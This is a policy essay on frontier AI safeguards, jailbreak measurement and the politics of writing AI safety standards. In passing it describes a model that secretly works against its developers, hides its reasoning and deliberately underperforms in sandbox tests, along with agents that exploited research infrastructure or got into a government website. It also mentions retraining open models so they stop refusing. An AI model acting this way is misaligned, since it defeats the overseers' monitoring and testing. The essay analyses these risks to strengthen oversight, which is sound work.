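Any safeguard can fail, so developers combine several. In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The importance of each layer changes over three stages.

During research, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment and relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It limits what the model may do, runs it in virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also uses teams of its strongest models to continually test for ways to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses first. The model then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. The model needs wider access to be useful at these stages, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and system-level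 controls.

At the safety review before each move, reviewers must judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. OpenAI had already promised in 2025 to write Safeguards Reports on how it designs protections and verifies that they work, alongside its capability reports.

To judge the combination, the reviewers need to know how often the layers would fail together. Suppose each of four layers fails to stop a dangerous action one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times (0.1<sup>4</sup>). If a shared cause also defeats all four once in 100 times, they fail together about once in 99 times (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101).

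A fifth independent layer would cut the total only from 1.01 to 1.001 percent. Halving the chance of the shared cause would nearly halve the total, to 0.51 percent. A developer in this position should look for what the existing layers have in common rather than add more.

OpenAI's layers of safeguards seem to share some causes of failure. In July the agents exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure that several workloads shared. A model that secretly worked against its developers and hid its reasoning would both defeat the alignment layer and weaken monitoring. If it also helped test the sandbox, it could deliberately underperform, making the sandbox look stronger than it was.

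Testing also can't easily rule out shared causes of failure. Testers need only a few hundred trials to show that one layer fails about one time in ten. To be 95 percent confident that all four layers fail together less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 serious attempts without a joint failure (0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). In practice, the developer has to argue that the layers are independent, and critics of its safety case should examine that claim closely.

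### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections work only while the developer controls the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. In *Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that people can modify these models however they like, use them without oversight and spread copies that no one can recall.

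Someone who downloads an open model's weights can run them without the developer's filters or monitoring. No company can close that user's account, and the user can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. If the developer left out some dangerous knowledge, the user still has to find it and add it back, so choosing training data carefully may be worth more for an open model than for a closed one, though it only delays a capable attacker.

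The protection on an open model also has to last much longer. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that somebody finds a reliable way to make a model help with a serious attack. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by changing its filters or withdrawing the model. Nobody can withdraw the copies of an open model, and the chance that somebody has found a way reaches about 40 percent over ten years (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

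Open weights also have safety benefits. Casper and colleagues point out that they allow more open research and testing, so outsiders can find faults that a developer missed or kept quiet about. Casper and colleagues also list 16 unsolved technical problems, from training data to monitoring how models spread, and say there is still little research on safety tools made for open models.

Open models also tend to be more vulnerable to attack even before anyone tampers with them. Gray Swan tests models against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Within 15 attacks, Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, but the partnership doesn't seem to have protected its model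 from a poor result.

These figures matter most to an honest business that hosts an open model itself and needs it to resist attacks by others. They are much less useful for judging the risk from a criminal host, who would remove the safeguards anyway.

### Measuring the strength of safeguards

Gray Swan's rates compare models on fixed tests. Models can also be compared by how much it costs to break them, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published such a ranking in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

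| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Cost would be a good key control indicator for SaferAI's method because it can be compared with what different attackers can afford. The ranking also shows that one company's safeguards can't protect the public on their own, since someone who fails with Fable 5 can spend $58 on Grok instead.

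The zeros should be interpreted with some caution, because an attack that worked on 70 percent of requests wouldn't count as universal but might still be enough for a criminal. FAR.AI also used only combinations of publicly documented methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by a researcher who worked on such tests, reports that a universal jailbreak has since made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI describes its accompanying standard for safeguards as a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

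Developers also need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. The framework uses four scores, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
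| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, so a jailbreak that anyone can find and use still matters little on this scale if it only gives a criminal what they could already buy elsewhere.

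This makes sense for a security team with more reports than it can handle. But the baseline moves as models and tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 2 this year and 0 in 2028 while doing just as much damage. Marginal risk has the same weakness. The scale also rates only jailbreaks that somebody has found, and a badly tested model may have none on record.

In July, Anthropic and its partners had proposed their own scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Tom's Hardware calls the two scales strikingly similar, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped to write the new one. The Forum is taking comments on its scale until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it yet.

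### Which safeguards could support a number

The evidence is strongest for filters on models that developers run themselves. FAR.AI's 1,500 failed attacks on Fable 5 are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.2 percent per attempt (0.998<sup>1,500</sup> ≈ 0.05). If 200 people a year tried to get help with a serious attack, and each got five attempts before the company stopped them, about two would succeed each year at that rate, and about 40 would at the 4.4 percent rate in Anthropic's classifier test.

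A company could use such a figure in a risk model if it stated the figure's date and the kinds of attack covered. It would also need evidence that its limit on attempts works, because someone who could make 1,500 attempts at the same 0.2 percent success rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The evidence on monitoring is enough to estimate a response time, but not the share of failures that monitoring misses, which a risk model would need. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Even if that count is right, turning it into a rate would require knowing how many comparable runs went well and how many failures nobody noticed. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI have access to its monitoring systems and could help to provide those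 figures.

Trained behaviour can support an estimate of how often a model will cheat or overstep on ordinary tasks like those in the tests, but not yet if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data could justify the lowest risk estimate of any safeguard, because the protection would hold however many times an attacker tried. But the developer would first have to show that the model can't cause the harm, even with search tools and further training, and no capability test can show that with certainty.

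## Who should write the standard, and when?

An aircraft maker that wants to rely on a safeguard can look up what evidence the regulator will accept. AI developers have no such guidance, so each decides for itself when it has enough evidence. Some researchers think it is too early to write a standard for frontier AI. Others think governments can't wait, because they have already passed laws that require risk assessments without specifying how to do them.

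### The argument for waiting

A standard written too early can lock in a weak method. Once companies have trained their staff in it and auditors have learned to check it, few have much reason to switch to a better one.

A standard can also become outdated very quickly. SaferAI's fictional rule required a certain level of security for any model that scored 60 percent on Cybench. Leading models already scored about 55 percent in October 2025. If a committee had adopted the rule then, nearly every new leading model would probably soon have reached 60 percent, and the rule would have required the same security for all of them, however much more dangerous the later ones were.

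Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about whether international standards bodies could deal with advanced AI. The experts credited these bodies with a strong reputation, sound procedures, members from many countries and a record of influential standards. But they thought the bodies would struggle to get companies to adopt a standard, involve the right people, settle questions of value and keep up with a fast-moving, complicated technology.

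Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established. For "leading-edge" technical issues, the bodies should develop partners to act as intermediaries between regulators and companies. So even this argument for waiting applies to only part of the work.

Questions of value are also a poor reason to delay the standard. A committee of engineers can agree on how a company should record its risk tolerance, but it has no mandate to decide how many deaths the public should accept. Waiting five years won't give it that mandate, so someone else has to make the decision.

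### The argument for acting now

*Risk Tiers*, a paper from the Oxford group Ziosi belongs to, accepts that developers' differing practices have encouraged useful experiments. But the differences also make it hard to see the overall risk, tell how much each developer adds to it, and compare companies' methods. The paper therefore calls for a more standardised way of sorting risks into tiers that still leaves room for innovation.

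Without a common standard, each company sets the criteria for judging its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might reach three different verdicts on the model that could help a chemistry graduate poison sixty people, and each could truthfully report that it had followed its own framework.

Even if a standard is delayed, companies' own procedures can become as hard to change as a published one, because companies are already hiring staff and building software around them. Outsiders also have less say in these procedures than in a standard.

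The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are often talking about different parts of a standard. The February 2026 review attributed most of the open problems it listed to companies' practice rather than unsettled science. For example, a standard could require developers to consider which tools and permissions a model will have, without specifying any benchmarks.

Parts of risk models could also be standardised early. Jackson and colleagues point out that if two groups model the same attack with different kinds of diagram, their results are hard to compare. They suggest that groups could share components, such as a list of the steps an attacker takes. Groups that agreed on the steps could still use different probabilities.

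A committee could build on existing work. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares company frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies where each could strengthen the other.

Aviation offers a model for separating requirements that should last from methods that should change. The FAA fixes the limit on catastrophic failures but treats the methods for showing compliance as guidance, and it was able to keep one version of that guidance for 36 years. Whoever writes the equivalent for AI would need to replace tests within months, without reopening the rest of the document. The case for acting now is strong for duties such as keeping records, reporting incidents and giving assessors access, but much weaker for naming specific tests and the scores that count as dangerous.

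### The circle in the European Code

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to model the systemic risks of their most advanced systems using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define these methods, and that researchers haven't agreed on what they are.

This is circular, because a European official assessing the state of the art will naturally look at what the leading developers do, while the developers look to the Code for what they should do. Suppose one developer submits four pages describing how a terrorist might use its model, and another submits a simulation built from hundreds of expert estimates. Each can call its method state of the art. The official might prefer the simulation, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their own simulation.

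A regulator who reads every submission can tell the weakest developers to match the strongest. SaferAI's scores suggest that most companies could greatly improve their governance by copying the best published provisions, but that their risk analysis would still be weak, because nobody has developed a better method for them to copy.

Under the AI Act, developers may rely on the Code until the EU has a harmonised standard, which European standards committees write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In writing one, the committees would have to settle what the Code left open.

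### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely more on publication than the European rules do.

| | What developers must do | Who receives it or enforces it | Largest fine | What the law leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents; those that sign the Code also submit a framework and a report on each model | The Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | How to model and estimate risk |
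| California | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model | The attorney general enforces; a state emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | Thresholds, tests and how much to use outside assessors |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general enforces; a new office in the financial regulator oversees developers | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Much the same as California |

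A developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The size of a fine matters less, though, if nobody can prove a violation. A European official would have to show that a company's method fell short of the state of the art, which is undefined. A Californian prosecutor would have an easier job if the company had promised something specific in its framework, so companies have a reason to promise little. A common standard would remove much of this incentive, because companies with vague frameworks would have to meet it too.

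SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry consensus into their frameworks. But a company could probably satisfy this by citing ISO 31000, which contains no requirements.

Illinois goes further on verification by requiring independent audits from 2028. An audit compares what a company has done with a set of criteria, so its value depends heavily on who wrote them. Suppose one developer has promised to run every hacking test at least 100 times, and another has promised "appropriate testing". If the auditor can judge each company only against its own framework, the first fails if it stops at 90 runs, while the second can pass with 5. That leaves a little over a year to write better criteria before the audit requirement takes effect.

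The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless a developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. Governments that want outside evaluations may therefore have to help train and pay evaluators.

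### One national rule or many

A bill in the US Congress would make independent audits a national requirement. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also require risk management frameworks, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with stricter requirements for larger developers.

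The original bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary on 19 November that replaces this ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Trahan had not yet released the full text.

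The same dispute over timing arises with state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a federal proposal to override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most.

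That cost matters for many kinds of AI law, but it matters less here because the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and these companies can afford lawyers in several states. A federal floor also lets other states see whether Illinois's audits find anything before copying the requirement, which is useful as long as nobody knows which method works best.

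The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and the new Congress may return to the bill. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster.

### Who has the knowledge, and who has the independence

Whoever writes the standard should understand frontier models, be independent of the companies that build them, revise the standard quickly and be able to make developers follow it. None of the main candidates meets all four criteria.

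| Body | Expertise | Independence from developers | Speed | Power to enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO and the European committees | Strong on risk management, weaker on frontier models | Moderate, since companies supply many of the experts | Slow | None of their own, but law can give their standards force |
| NIST | Strong | High | Moderate | None, unless Congress provides it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Very strong | Low | Fast | None |
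| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Very strong | Low as reported | Unproven | Not yet set out |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Strong | Mixed, since the laboratory builds models itself | Fast | None |

ISO typically takes about three years to develop a standard. If it began one for frontier AI in January 2027, developers might get it in 2030, after replacing their models many times. The European committees missed their April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems. ISO and the European committees are much better suited to writing the lasting parts of a standard than its list of tests.

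National AI safety institutes could supply some of the expertise the committees lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes' link to government gives them credibility, and that they can bring together developers and people who represent the public interest. An institute could also update a set of tests without waiting for every country on a committee to agree.

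NIST has a similar advantage in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models. NIST's authority doesn't come from developers, but the government of the day sets its budget and priorities. The frameworks it has written so far are voluntary.

The Frontier Model Forum can draw on the people who build and attack these models. It has published technical reports on thresholds and safeguards, and it released its jailbreak scale for comment within months of the summer's incidents. But its members are the companies that a standard would restrain, so it has a strong incentive to describe what they already do as good practice. The Forum's work is more useful as evidence for a standard written by someone else than as the standard itself.

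Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a red line should suspend development or deployment. The framework takes its steps largely from ISO 31000, so an international standard would have some common ground to start from, but Chinese and American developers might still put the red lines in different places.

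### The companies' own authority

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on the body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These details come mostly from The Information's report.

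*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, describes The Information's findings more fully. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. These are nearly the same matters that the laws leave open. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, but nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

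The companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA works partly because brokers who deal with the public have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The new body's enforcement powers remain unclear. Without compulsory membership, penalties or government oversight, it would resemble the Frontier Model Forum much more than FINRA.

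The authority's founders could also set rules for competitors who had no part in writing them, because the authority would write the criteria that decide which models need assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. 李 also reports that some people in the industry worry the arrangement would create a barrier to entry and keep some rivals, especially developers of open models, from helping to write the standards.

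Competition law may also make it hard for developers to write a standard together. Dario Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". His worry is reasonable if the companies agree on how fast to release models or who may enter the market, but much weaker if they only agree on how to report an incident. A public body that approved each rule could allow the second kind of agreement and block the first. This is another reason to copy that part of FINRA's arrangement, which the current plan omits.

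In the same month, Elon Musk suggested instead that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. A rival has the skill and the incentive to find faults, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to give a competitor enough access to test their models well. The scheme would still need a neutral party to settle disagreements about the results.

### From the White House accord to binding rules

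On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

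The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when US officials met its signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

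The accord's deadline for auditors falls a month before its deadline for standards. The auditors could use that month to comment on drafts, but the companies would still choose both the auditor and the standards. The accord sets a fast schedule and would bring external auditors to some signatories for the first time. But it doesn't give the public a common measure, and a company that missed the deadlines would be embarrassed but not fined.

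OpenAI has also called on the United States to lead an effort to set international standards, according to NDTV Profit. The standards would cover how to measure capabilities, assess progress towards AI that improves itself, keep people in charge of automated research and report incidents. National safety institutes and other technical bodies would develop common benchmarks and risk assessments. OpenAI said the standards wouldn't automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements.

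OpenAI's plan is a way to obtain common tests and severity levels. Shared severity levels would help a government in Tokyo understand an incident in California. But under this plan alone, a developer could still release a model that failed every test. Each country would have to decide whether to attach consequences to the results.

Other international efforts have the same gap. In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which they agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*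 (2026) reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to outline his ideas later in December.

Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of 7 October would combine NIST's expertise with legal force. MeriTalk reports that the agency would write risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, including agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need.

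In principle, this is the strongest answer to the problem of companies assessing themselves, because someone other than the developer would write the criteria and check the result. It would depend heavily on NIST's ability to revise its standards quickly. If auditors had to apply an outdated test before a company could release a model, they could delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one. The proposal is still a framework, not a law. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that would handle such a bill, and she may become its chair after the November elections.

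Australia has announced a similar combination. On 10 November, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, the government said it would legislate mandatory standards for frontier AI companies. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, start date or threshold for deciding which companies are covered.
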